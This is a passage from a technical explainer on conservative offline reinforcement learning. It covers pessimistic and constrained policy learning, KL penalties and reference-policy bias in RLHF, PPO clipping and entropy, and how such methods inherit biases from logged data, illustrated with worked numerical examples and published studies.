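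Pessimism can also outperform imitation on nearly perfect data if the exact action matters in only a few situations. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes, but it has to steer precisely through the door. Rewards let a pessimistic learner discover that most choices in the room are harmless, whereas an imitation learner tries to copy them all.

The experiments support the theory, though the results on expert data depended on tuning. On 11 tasks with expert data, untuned conservative Q-learning scored below imitation on nine and above it on one. After the researchers tuned it, without running new trials to do so, it scored above imitation on eight. The differences were largest when it learned from a noisy expert and imitation learned from an equal amount of clean expert data. In three robot-arm tasks, it succeeded in 86 to 92 percent of attempts, compared with 15 to 33 percent for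 imitation.

Noise helped because it gave the learner examples of what happens after a mistake. Pessimism made good use of those examples, but they were in the data only because the researchers who collected it had added noise to a scripted expert.

### No rule is best on every problem

Jin and colleagues conclude that pessimism is *minimax optimal* for a broad class of tasks, apart from factors that depend on the task's size. A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a smaller loss on its own worst problem. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) challenge the idea that only pessimism meets this standard.

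They study the choice among k actions in a single situation, with a fixed number of trials for each. Their family of rules picks the action with the highest value of

observed mean + α ÷ √(number of trials)

A negative α gives the lower confidence bound, zero gives the plain average, and a positive α gives the upper bound. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a loss much smaller than 1 ÷ √(trials of the least-tried action). They also prove that, as long as α isn't too large in either direction, pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules all come within a logarithmic factor of this limit, which makes them nearly equal by the minimax standard.

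The rules tie because we can choose a different bad problem for each one. If C is worth 0.75, the lower bound picks A and loses 0.15. If C is worth 0.45, the upper bound still picks C about nine times in ten, because three successes in C's ten trials are enough, and it loses 0.17 compared with B each time. Ten trials of C are too few to rule out either case.

This is consistent with the proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that picking the action with the highest observed mean can fail however long the log is. Their proof is limited to problems in which the data cover the best action well. Xiao and colleagues also allow problems in which the best action has the fewest trials, and pessimism fails on those too.

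Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule learning from a fixed log can do nearly as well on every problem as the best rule for that problem. Some algorithms that learn by live trial and error do meet a standard of this kind. The proof uses two mirror-image problems, one in which the first action is better and one in which the second is. A rule that leans slightly toward the first action makes fewer mistakes on the first problem, and its mirror image makes fewer on the second. Any single rule must do worse than one of these two rules on one of the problems, and the ratio between their losses grows without limit as the log gets longer. However, all the losses in these problems shrink toward zero, so a rule may be far from the best in relative terms while losing almost nothing.

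Pessimism succeeds when at least one good action has been tried often, however many bad actions have little data. Optimism succeeds when there is a good action and every worse action has been tried often enough to rule it out. If all the well-tried actions are bad, pessimism selects one of them, while optimism selects an untried one.

Simulations with 100 actions confirmed this. The lower bound did best when the incumbent had mostly taken either the best action or the tenth best, and had tried the others a little. The upper bound did best when the incumbent had neglected either the best action or the ten best, and had spread its trials over the rest.

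### The case for favoring pessimism

Xiao and colleagues offer two reasons to prefer pessimism despite the tie. One is that its bad case should be rare. Suppose m of the k actions, chosen at random, have plenty of data. Pessimism then has a better guarantee than optimism unless those are the m worst actions. The probability of that is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose m actions from k, which is 1 in 252 when five of ten actions have plenty of data, but 1 in 2 when one of two does.

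The argument compares upper limits on the loss, but the simulations showed the same pattern for actual losses. As the number of actions grew, the lower-bound rule soon became the best of the three on nearly all randomly generated problems. In the running example, two of the three actions, A and B, have plenty of data, so the probability of the bad case would be 1 in 3. The example is the bad case because A and B are the two worst actions.

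The other reason is a different standard, which they call *weighted minimax*. It divides the loss on each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best action's value, even when you already know which action is best. By this standard, pessimism's worst result stays within a logarithmic factor of a constant, while the other two rules can do worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

In the log with ten trials of C, the typical error in estimating C's mean is about 0.14. Choosing by the lower bound means passing over C and losing 0.15, so the weighted loss is about 1. In the thousand-action log that Buckman and colleagues devised, 10,000 trials are enough to estimate the best action's mean to within about 0.001. Choosing the action with the highest observed mean leads to a loss of 0.98, so the weighted loss is nearly 1,000.

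The weighting counts a failure to find a good action heavily when the action is well documented and lightly when it is poorly documented. That is reasonable for a company that will use the log once and never collect more data. But it gives little weight to the failures that produce lock-in, where the best action has few records because the incumbent avoided it. Xiao and colleagues present the result as a description of when pessimism helps, and it does not contradict their finding that no rule is best everywhere.

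In *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022) similarly conclude that pessimism may have no special role in offline learning, but remains an effective way to get strong guarantees relative to policies that the data covers well.

### When the omissions are systematic

The argument that the bad case is rare assumes that chance decided which actions have plenty of data. But incumbents usually avoid actions for a reason, and the effect of pessimism depends on that reason.

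If the incumbent was competent, it avoided actions mainly because they were bad, so its seldom taking an action is evidence against that action. For example, a doctor who has never prescribed a certain combination of drugs may know that it is dangerous. Pessimism then does even better than in the calculation with random omissions.

Actions can also be rare or missing in the data for reasons that have little to do with their value. A drug released last year has a short record in every hospital, however good it is. A treatment may be missing because an insurer refused to pay for it, or because a guideline from 20 years ago ruled it out. Such reasons tend to exclude whole groups of related actions at once, which random omissions rarely do.

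Suppose there are 20 treatments and only ten have been tried often. If those ten are a random selection, the best of them will rank about second among all 20 on average, so pessimism loses little. The probability that the ten include none of the five best treatments is about 1.6 percent. But if a guideline excludes the family those five belong to, the ten will never include them, and a pessimistic learner can do no better than the sixth-best treatment.

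Combining data from many sources helps only if their omissions differ. If each of ten hospitals independently has a 50% chance of neglecting the best treatment, all ten will neglect it about one time in a thousand. But if they all follow the same guideline, the combined log has the same gap as each hospital's log, and the additional data makes the well-tried treatments look even safer.

Learning from similar actions partly solves this problem. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) develops a method in which related actions share hidden characteristics, so records of one inform estimates for the others. Aouali proves that the method's loss, averaged over problems that match its assumptions about how actions are related, shrinks as the log grows, even if the incumbent never took some actions. If a guideline excludes one drug, the method can still learn about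 it from related drugs in the log, unless the guideline excludes the whole family.

Gabbianelli and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which an opponent sets the rewards and can hide the best ones among the actions that the incumbent takes least. Their algorithm is guaranteed a small loss only relative to policies that the incumbent's choices cover well, and the guarantee weakens as coverage gets worse. They don't try to compete with a policy that finds the hidden rewards.

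Earlier pessimistic training is another systematic cause of omissions. The successor that always takes A avoids C because C had only ten trials, too few for even perfect results to change its choice. Its avoidance of C therefore adds no information about C's value, but someone who reads the next log without knowing this could easily take C's absence as the judgment of a competent system. The random draw in Xiao and colleagues' argument also happens only once in such a series, so a company keeps the set of well-tried actions it starts with through later updates, whether that set is good or bad.

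## Constraints that keep a new policy near the old one

The other main family of conservative rules, besides pessimism, restricts the policy and leaves the scores unchanged. To isolate the effect of the restriction, suppose the company with the log of 10,000 requests knows that the true means are 0.60 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.75 for C. There is then no estimation error, so if a rule still underuses C, its constraint is the only cause.

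The table compares four such rules. A *support constraint* forbids only the actions that the incumbent never takes. A frequency threshold forbids any action that the incumbent takes less than 30 percent as often as its most frequent action. Baseline bootstrapping copies the incumbent's probability for every action with fewer than 100 records and does not restrict the choice among the others. A *KL penalty* lowers the new policy's score for departing from the incumbent's frequencies, here at a strength of 0.1.

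| Rule | A | B | C | Reward per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.602 |
| Support constraint | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.750 |
| Frequency threshold | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Baseline bootstrapping | 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.620 |
| KL penalty | 87.8% | 11.8% | 0.4% | 0.603 |

Only the support constraint lets the new policy make full use of C. Under the frequency threshold, the new policy earns slightly less than the incumbent because the threshold removes both of the better actions.

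### Support and density constraints

A KL penalty is a *density constraint*: it penalizes departures from the incumbent's action frequencies. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) argue that such constraints are stricter than necessary. Their objection is clearest when the incumbent chooses almost at random. Suppose it has tried ten actions 1,000 times each, nine of them worth 0.5 and one worth 0.9. The data are enough to identify the best action, and a support constraint allows the learner to take it every time. With a KL penalty ten times as strong as the one in the table, the learner would choose that action for only 14 percent of requests, for an average reward of 0.56.

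BEAR aims to restrict which actions the new policy may take but not how often it takes them. An upper limit on its loss has two parts. One grows as the constraint allows more policies, because some of them reach situations and actions that the data cover badly. The other shrinks, because a larger set is more likely to include a good policy. A small grid in which the old policy usually walks to the wrong corner illustrates the trade-off. With no constraint, errors from rarely visited squares spread to the well-recorded ones. If the learner must evaluate only the old policy's behavior, the errors stay small, but it never learns the way to the correct corner. With an intermediate constraint, most of the errors stay confined and the learner still finds a good route.

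The formal version of BEAR excludes actions whose probability under the incumbent falls below a small cutoff. A cutoff of 0.0005 allows C, but a cutoff of 0.01 excludes it, and the learner picks B. In practice some cutoff is unavoidable because a log shows only part of the incumbent's support. The working algorithm is looser still, comparing samples from the two policies using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. This statistic is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so frequencies still have some influence.

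The frequency threshold in the table comes from a version of batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) for tasks with a fixed list of actions. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) divide each action's probability by that of the incumbent's most likely action and exclude the action if the ratio is at or below a threshold. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold of 1 gives imitation. They used 0.3. The ratio is 0.11 for B and 0.001 for C, so the rule excludes both.

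"Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" tested BCQ on nine Atari games, using 10 million records from a partly trained program. BCQ scored higher than every other offline method on all nine, but on most games it only matched the program that had produced the data when that program played without random moves. The paper describes the result as "closer to robust imitation" than to real offline learning.

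The experiment's settings nearly guarantee that BCQ stays close to the incumbent. The incumbent had one favorite move in each situation and made random moves a fifth of the time in most episodes. Even in a game with only four moves, it chose its favorite about 88 percent of the time and each other move about 4 percent, a ratio of about 0.05, far below BCQ's threshold of 0.3. Another move could pass only where BCQ's model of the incumbent did not clearly identify the favorite. The threshold therefore ruled out most of the alternatives that the random moves were meant to provide evidence about.

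*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that BCQ cannot discover an action the incumbent never takes, however large the sample. More data doesn't help with actions below the threshold either, because a longer log in the same proportions leaves their ratios unchanged.

### Copying the incumbent where records are few

Baseline bootstrapping uses the number of records instead of relative frequency. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, designed the method to rarely do worse than the existing policy, which they call the baseline. An action with fewer than a set minimum number of records keeps its baseline probability, and all the remaining probability goes to the best of the other actions. In the example, C keeps its 0.1 percent and B takes over A's share.

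The rule is safe because it doesn't change how often the policy uses C. Both policies use C for one request in a thousand, so C's value, whatever it is, cancels out when we compare them. The comparison then depends only on A and B, which have long records. The argument is more complicated in tasks with several steps, but Laroche and colleagues prove that the new policy's shortfall is limited with high probability.

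The proven limit is very loose. In the running example, with a minimum of 100 records and a risk of 5 percent, it allows a shortfall of about 1.3, although rewards only run from 0 to 1. Lowering the main term of the formula to 0.1 would take a minimum of about 17,500 records, and no action in the log has that many, so the rule would return the incumbent unchanged. Researchers choose the minimum by experiment instead. A follow-up, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), uses 10, which is just low enough to let the new policy change how often it picks C.

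Freezing C also keeps it in the data. If the company adds each new log to the old ones, C gains about ten records per round and reaches 100 after nine more rounds. The rule can then choose C, and with 100 records C's estimate would almost certainly be higher than B's. If the company trains only on the latest log, C has about ten records every time and stays at 0.1 percent indefinitely.

Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can reduce the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it. It has no safety guarantee, but in their experiments it was safer than the original and usually earned more. However, it can lock in a mistake when a company retrains repeatedly. Ten trials of C will give an observed mean below 0.62 about 22 percent of the time. The variant then drops C in favor of B, and the company collects no more records of C that could correct the mistake. Laroche and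 colleagues acknowledge that it may be better to keep trying rarely tried actions when the data come in several batches.

### How a KL penalty reweights the incumbent

The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability), weighted by the new probabilities. A policy trained with a KL penalty maximizes

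average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

where β sets the strength of the penalty, and the *reference policy* is the one to which the penalty ties the new policy. In the example, the reference is the incumbent.

The solution follows from one observation. At the best policy, moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another can't raise the total. The quantity

reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

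must therefore be the same for every action, since otherwise it would pay to shift probability toward the action with the higher value. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability = old probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ a constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, calls this solution classical, and several families of training methods rest on it.

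Dividing the formula for A by the formula for C removes the constant:

new odds of A over C = old odds × e^(−reward gap ÷ β)

The old odds are 900 to 1. The reward gap is 0.15, so with β at 0.1 the penalty allows the odds to fall by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. They end at about 200 to 1. For C to overtake A, the gap divided by β must exceed the logarithm of the old odds:

0.15 ÷ β > ln 900 ≈ 6.8

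This requires β to be below about 0.022. C's share of the requests rises abruptly as β falls past that point, from 2 percent at a β of 0.05 to 61 percent at 0.02 and more than 99.9 percent at 0.01.

Under this condition, the old preferences that survive most easily are those for actions that are only slightly worse, which can persist even under a weak penalty. B's reward is 0.02 higher than A's, but B starts at odds of about 9 to 1 against, so it overtakes A only if β is below 0.009. The required β changes slowly with an action's rarity, because rarity enters through a logarithm. If the incumbent had used C for one request in a million instead of one in a thousand, the required β would fall from 0.022 to about 0.011. An action with an old probability of zero stays at zero for any β, because the formula multiplies by that probability.

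A KL penalty can guard against faulty rewards. But like the deduction in conservative Q-learning, it depends on how often the old policy chose each action, not on the number of records, so it doesn't weaken as the evidence improves unless someone lowers β.

### The reference policy in preference training

The same formula applies to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common method of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the resulting rewards with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trained model can inherit the reference model's preferences even if the reward model represents people's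 preferences perfectly.

Under the standard reward model, the odds that people prefer one answer to another are e^(reward gap). If 70 percent of people prefer the first of two answers, the gap is ln(70 ÷ 30), or about 0.85. With β at 1, the trained model's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second are the reference model's odds multiplied by 70 ÷ 30. The table gives the resulting probability of the first answer, considering only these two.

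| People who prefer the first answer | Reference policy | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 90% | 95% |
| 70% | 10% | 21% |
| 70% | 1% | 2% |

The trained model reflects people's preferences only if the reference model gave the possible answers equal probability. If the reference model gave the popular answer a 10 percent probability, training doubles it to 20 percent, so the trained model still gives other answers most of the time.

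Changing β doesn't solve the problem. For the prompt where the reference starts at 10 percent, a β of about 0.28 would bring the answer to exactly 70 percent. The same β would give the popular answer 99.5 percent on a prompt where the reference starts at 90 percent. With no penalty, the model would always give the majority's answer, even if the majority were only 51 percent. Xiao, Li and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same broad family doesn't remove the bias. Stopping the training early can reduce the bias, but the training target is still biased.

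They call the extreme case *preference collapse*. If the reference gives one of two answers nearly all the probability, so does the trained model, and minority views disappear. To see how often this might happen, they took many prompts and sampled two answers to each from Llama-2-7B and from the smaller OPT-1.3B. The reference's relative probabilities for the two answers were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

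That finding is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems. Much of the imbalance may come from length, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.8, an answer of 100 tokens is about 87 times as likely as one of 120 tokens, even if both express the same view. A view can also be worded in many ways, so the probability of one exact text is a poor measure of how often a model will express that view. The formula's bias is certain, but measuring its effect on minority opinions would require grouping answers by meaning.

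Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. With the right bonus, the trained model's odds of giving one answer rather than another match the odds that people prefer it, and the reference model no longer affects the result. Using this bonus alone failed badly on OPT-1.3B. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. The KL penalty had kept the model close to the reference, and so away from the enormous number of possible meaningless texts, on which the reward model is unreliable.

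The version that worked uses the reference mainly as a filter. It gives the new bonus to answers above a certain probability under the reference, and penalizes departures from the reference only for answers below that probability. This resembles a support constraint with a cutoff. It reduced the paper's measure of the distance between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Matching the spread of human preferences makes sense for a survey of tastes but not for arithmetic, where a model should always give the best answer.

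### Fixed and replaced references

In these calculations the reference stays the same. If the company repeats the training with the original incumbent as the reference, β at 0.1 and the same rewards, it gets the same policy every time, with C at 0.4 percent. If it makes each new policy the reference for the next round, the effects multiply.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8% | 11.8% | 0.4% |
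| 2 | 84.3% | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 76.9% | 15.4% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 59.1% | 14.5% | 26.5% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 9.0% | 60.7% |
| 6 | 9.6% | 3.5% | 86.8% |

Each round divides the odds of A over C by 4.5, so C overtakes A in the fifth round. Replacing the reference each round for five rounds gives the same policy as one round with a fixed reference and a fifth of the penalty. Replacing the reference therefore limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move.

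This depends on accurate reward estimates. An action whose reward is overestimated by 0.15 would rise just as quickly as C. An underestimate can be equally damaging. If C had succeeded in only five of its first ten trials, its estimate would be 0.50, and each round would cut its odds against A by a factor of 2.7. If the estimate stayed at 0.50, C would receive only about six more trials in all later rounds combined, assuming 10,000 requests per round. A fixed reference would at least keep C at a small but constant share.

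Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue in *SelfBC* that tying a policy to a fixed reference causes much of the excessive caution in offline reinforcement learning. When they gradually loosened a fixed constraint on simulated movement tasks, performance rose, then fell as training became unstable. Their method instead ties the new policy to a running average of the policies learned so far, starting from one trained with an ordinary constraint, so the reference can move away from the data in small steps. It did better than other policy constraints on the D4RL movement tasks, particularly when the data did not come from experts. Small steps can keep training stable, but because the dataset is fixed, they don't add evidence about actions missing from it.

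Language models offer a more direct comparison, because they can produce and test new answers during training. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics in two stages. In the second, they compared training without a KL penalty to training with a small one that used the original model as the reference. The penalty pulled the model back until it was almost identical to the reference, and its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, stopped improving. They dropped the penalty from their final training. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also omits the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started.

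Zhang keeps a KL penalty but measures it relative to whichever version of the model produced the data. Large training systems often learn from answers that an earlier version generated, so the reference model changes as newer versions start generating the answers.

### Ratio clipping

A popular alternative to a penalty is the clipping rule in proximal policy optimization, or PPO. The model generates a batch of answers, and the training program then adjusts the model, often in several steps, before generating another batch. For each token in the batch, the program calculates

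ratio = current probability ÷ probability when the model generated the token

It also calculates an *advantage*, which is positive if the answer did better than expected. The training objective for the token is the smaller of

ratio × advantage

and

(ratio, held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε) × advantage

With ε at the usual 0.2, a token in a successful answer stops contributing to the update once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes 1.2. *DAPO* explains that a token that began at 1 percent can therefore rise only to 1.2 percent, whereas one that began at 90 percent would reach the limit only at 108 percent, so the rule never stops it from rising. Adjustments for other tokens can still push a probability past the limit.

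Clipping resembles a density constraint whose reference is replaced after every batch. At 20 percent growth per batch, a token's probability would rise from 1 percent to more than 50 percent in 22 batches. Clipping alone therefore slows a rare token's rise but doesn't prevent it, provided the token keeps appearing in successful answers. If the model never samples the token, the update has no ratio to clip and nothing to learn from.

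Researchers suspect that clipping reduces the variety of what models write. They usually measure variety by *entropy*, which is zero if one option is certain and highest if all are equally likely. *DAPO* reports that in early runs with standard clipping, entropy fell quickly and answers to the same question became nearly identical. With the upper limit raised from 0.2 to 0.28, entropy stayed higher and accuracy on AIME rose from 36 to 38 percent, a gain of less than one problem out of 30. The lower limit stayed at 0.2 because relaxing it would let the probabilities of rare tokens fall toward zero. Other changes to the training raised the final score to 50 percent. The largest single gain came from leaving out questions that the model always or never answered correctly.

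Later experiments did not agree on the best limit. He, Liu and colleagues used a setup where entropy collapsed at a limit of 0.2. Raising the limit to 0.25 or 0.265 prevented an early collapse and improved test results, but at 0.28 entropy rose sharply and performance did not improve. They concluded that the best limit is "task-dependent". Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Part I* that it also depends on the model. For instruction-trained models, a higher limit slowed the fall in entropy and improved accuracy, with the best results at 0.32 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.28 for an 8-billion-parameter one. For models without that training, raising the limit hardly affected entropy and sometimes reduced accuracy.

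### How much diversity clipping costs

Three studies found that clipping affects few tokens, which may be evidence against it being the main cause of lost variety. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, measured about 0.02 percent of tokens clipped. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, found about 1 percent when training a model to give shorter answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues reported about 0.3 percent in models that gained little from a higher clipping limit, and they cite the low rate as one reason for the small gain.

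Clipping can matter even when it affects a small share of tokens. In a 10,000-token answer, 0.02 percent is two tokens and 1 percent is a hundred. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that the clipped tokens were often words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to come just before a change in reasoning. Suppressing such a word at a key point could keep the model from trying a different approach to the problem. In their experiments, too, a higher limit reduced the fall in entropy.

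Better evidence comes from training with only one update per batch, where every ratio equals 1 and clipping never applies. He, Liu and colleagues found that entropy still declined in this setup, but gradually, and that the final results were better. With two or four updates per batch, entropy collapsed quickly. The researchers attribute most of the damage to continued learning from answers that the current model did not produce.

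Clipping more tokens doesn't necessarily reduce variety, either. Su, Pan and colleagues added a rule that discards an update if the entropy at that point in the text has changed by more than 5 percent. The rule discarded updates for about 20 percent of tokens, a thousand times as many as standard clipping. Results still improved on most of their tests, and entropy became steadier. The discarded updates were mostly for mathematical symbols and other tokens that the model already predicted with near certainty, while updates for words that open a new line of reasoning were usually kept.

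Standard clipping therefore seems to contribute to the loss of variety in some setups, mainly those that reuse each batch several times, but it cannot be the whole cause. Raising the clipping limit is worth trying, but it won't bring back answers that the model no longer produces.

### Constraints that adjust during training

A fixed limit or penalty can suit one stage of training but not the next. He, Liu and colleagues found it very hard to choose the right size for a reward meant to keep entropy from falling. In one series of runs, a coefficient of 0.0001 failed to stop entropy from collapsing, while coefficients of 0.0005 and above eventually made it explode. In another comparison, the same coefficient led to falling entropy on one set of mathematics problems and rising entropy on another.

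They therefore let the reward's coefficient vary. After each step, the program compares the current entropy with a target of 0.2 and raises the coefficient by 0.005 if entropy is too low or lowers it by 0.005 if entropy is too high. The reward applies only while entropy is at or below the target. This prevented collapse and improved test results, though entropy remained unstable when the program made four adjustments per batch. They suspect that the reward, which covers the entire vocabulary, also raises the probability of many unwanted tokens.

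The rule from Su, Pan and colleagues adjusts differently, by measuring each change against the previous policy. They designed it for shifts that ordinary clipping misses. In their example, a policy gives four options probabilities of 85, 0, 15 and 0 percent, which become 82, 6.4, 7 and 4.6 percent after some training. If the batch contained only the first option, the ratio of new to old probability would be 0.96 and clipping would not take effect, although entropy has risen by more than half. On two AIME tests, their rule did better than a KL penalty at each strength they tried. But it limits only the change from one policy to the next and sets no minimum for entropy, so even if no update lowered entropy by more than 5 percent, 14 updates could halve it.

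Requiring a minimum entropy would not necessarily keep C in use. In the running example, a successor that splits its requests evenly between A and B never tries C, yet its entropy is 0.69, about twice the incumbent's 0.33.

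## Which of the old system's biases are inherited

In the running example, the incumbent's only fault is that it neglects C. Real records can mislead a successor in other ways too, and a rule that preserves one bias may have little effect on another.

*Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) describes two such problems using the example of a university that wants to admit students with high potential but can't observe potential, so it uses its students' grades instead. The university never sees what grades its rejected applicants would have earned, so its records have *selection bias* and cover mainly the kinds of students it already favored. If discrimination also gives some students lower grades than others with the same potential, the records have *label bias* too, and the grades mislead even for admitted students. Both differ from a bias in how often the incumbent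 took each action, such as the neglect of C.

The table shows how each bias responds to conservative training and to more data.

| Where the bias lies | Pessimism | Constraint tied to the incumbent | More records from the same system | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the incumbent took each action | Usually preserves it | Preserves it, unless only the support matters | Correct it slowly, if the incumbent still takes the action sometimes | Trials of the neglected actions |
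| Whose outcomes the incumbent observed | Usually preserves it | Preserves it | Do nothing for people the incumbent always rejects | Accepting some of those people |
| How the incumbent recorded outcomes | Leaves the error in place | Limits the harm if the incumbent behaved better than its records suggest | Make the learner more certain of the error | A separate measure of the outcome |

### How often the incumbent took each action

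Recommendation logs usually contain many records of popular items and few of the rest, so we expect pessimistic training to favor what is already popular. Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested this on video recommendations in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023). The Matthew effect is the tendency of the rich to get richer.

The test set of one of their datasets, KuaiRec, has none of the usual gaps because 1,411 users each watched all 3,327 videos. The researchers trained each method on a separate, ordinary log of 12.5 million views, then used the complete records to simulate users. The reward for a video was the viewing time divided by the video's length.

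They used MOPO, which trains a policy in a learned simulation and deducts reward for uncertain predictions. As they increased the deduction, the average reward per video rose because the policy took fewer chances on videos it had little data about. But a larger share of its recommendations also came from the dominant categories, the 12 out of 31 that together cover 80 percent of the items in the training data.

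The next table compares MOPO, the same approach without a penalty, and a version that Gao and colleagues designed to restore variety. It includes a second dataset, KuaiRand, with over a million randomly chosen recommendations and clicks as the reward.

| Dataset | Method | Total reward per session | Reward per video | Videos per session | Share from dominant categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
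| KuaiRec | No penalty | 12.0 | 0.77 | 15.6 | 36% |
| KuaiRec | MOPO | 11.4 | 0.89 | 12.8 | 48% |
| KuaiRec | Entropy-adjusted | 20.5 | 0.77 | 26.7 | 38% |
| KuaiRand | No penalty | 10.9 | 0.43 | 25.3 | 31% |
| KuaiRand | MOPO | 10.9 | 0.44 | 25.0 | 34% |
| KuaiRand | Entropy-adjusted | 11.9 | 0.43 | 27.6 | 30% |

The entropy-adjusted method keeps the deduction for uncertainty and adds a bonus that depends on the last few videos in the session. The bonus is larger if earlier recommendation systems showed a wide variety of videos after those same ones. The choice of next video doesn't change the current bonus, but it affects later ones, so over a whole session the method favors videos that lead to parts of the log with more variety. Gao and colleagues call this counterfactual exploration. However, the method gathers no new evidence and can only use the variety that the old systems supplied.

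On KuaiRec, MOPO earned more reward per video than the unpenalized method but less in total, because its sessions were shorter. Under the researchers' rules, a simulated user quit when the system repeated a category within a window of four rounds, and every session ended after at most 30 videos. They based the quitting rule on real viewing and listening logs, in which people who received more repetitive content were less likely to return the next day, even among similarly active people. This correlation doesn't show how soon a real viewer would quit. With a window of one round, other methods that learn a model of the users could beat the entropy-adjusted method.

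The large gain on KuaiRec is also weaker evidence about dominant categories than it seems. The entropy-adjusted method drew 38 percent of its recommendations from them, compared with 36 percent for the unpenalized method, and both earned the same reward per video. The entropy-adjusted method's total reward was 70 percent higher only because its sessions lasted longer. It had learned to avoid repetition within a session, which is different from recommending neglected categories more often.

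All of these shares are well below the 80 percent of items that the dominant categories cover. MOPO therefore preserved more of the log's emphasis than the unpenalized method did, without exaggerating it. On KuaiRand, the penalty barely changed reward and raised the dominant share by only about four percentage points.

Other conservative methods didn't always favor the dominant categories, and their results varied widely. Batch-constrained Q-learning took 67 percent of its recommendations from these categories on KuaiRec and nearly 100 percent on KuaiRand. Conservative Q-learning took 78 percent on KuaiRand but only 39 percent on KuaiRec, about the same as the entropy-adjusted method. The KuaiRec result was hardly a success, because sessions lasted only about three videos and the share varied enormously. A simple optimistic method, which scores videos by their upper confidence bounds, took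 81 percent on KuaiRec and 79 percent on KuaiRand, so dropping pessimism doesn't guarantee variety.

### Unequal results from balanced records

Even if the old system took every action equally often, the new one may serve some people better than others. In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained policies to maximize average reward, without pessimism, and compared the results for different groups.

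One test used data about drug use to create a task with four possible answers. The incumbent guessed at random, so it was right about a quarter of the time for both men and women, with a gap of 2 percentage points. The trained policy was right 52 percent of the time for one group and 43 percent for the other. Accuracy rose for both groups, but the gap grew to about 9 points.

They also used 320,120 records of messages reminding patients to collect a prescription. The policy chose among 12 sending times. The original messages went out as soon as the medicine was ready, and the researchers treat this timing as roughly random. After those messages, 73 percent of women and 69 percent of men collected their medicine. The researchers estimate that the trained policy would raise these figures to 80 and 73 percent, widening the gap from 4 points to 7.

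The incumbent had no preference for particular actions, so such a preference can't explain the wider gap in the drug-use test. The trained policy increased the average, and its objective didn't require it to help both groups equally. Guo and colleagues therefore added a limit on the gap between groups to the objective, which gives more weight during training to the group with worse results. For the reminders, the estimated rate was then 79 percent for women, one point lower than with unrestricted training, and 75 percent for men, two points higher.

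A company that finds such a gap between groups could easily blame the old system or a conservative training rule. Comparing each group's results under the old system and its successor would show whether the gap is new. If it is, weakening the penalty or collecting a more balanced log may not reduce it.

### People whose outcomes were never observed

Selection bias often takes the form of *selective labels*, where the records include an outcome only for people who received a particular decision, usually a favorable one. A bank learns whether a borrower repays but not whether a rejected applicant would have. An action such as approving a loan can then be common in the log overall but almost never appear for some kinds of applicants.

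Suppose a bank breaks even if 70 percent of its borrowers repay. It has made 900 loans to salaried applicants and ten to self-employed ones, eight of whom repaid. If it scores both groups by the lower confidence bound, with a total risk of 5 percent, the deduction for the self-employed is 0.43, which lowers their score from 0.80 to 0.37. The bank therefore rejects all self-employed applicants. As with C, even ten repayments out of ten would not have changed that. With a steady repayment rate of 80 percent, the group would need 185 loans to reach the 70 percent threshold, and loans to salaried applicants would not count toward that total.

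A constraint that ties the new policy to the old one might keep a few of these loans going, so the case for lending could slowly improve.

Even without pessimism, errors against a group can last longer than errors in its favor. A greedy learner, which trusts the observed average, would lend to the self-employed after eight repayments out of ten. But if the true repayment rate is 80 percent, there is about a 12 percent chance that six or fewer of the ten will repay. The greedy bank would then stop lending to the group and never discover its mistake. A bank that overestimates a group's repayment rate keeps lending and sees the defaults, so its mistake tends to correct itself.

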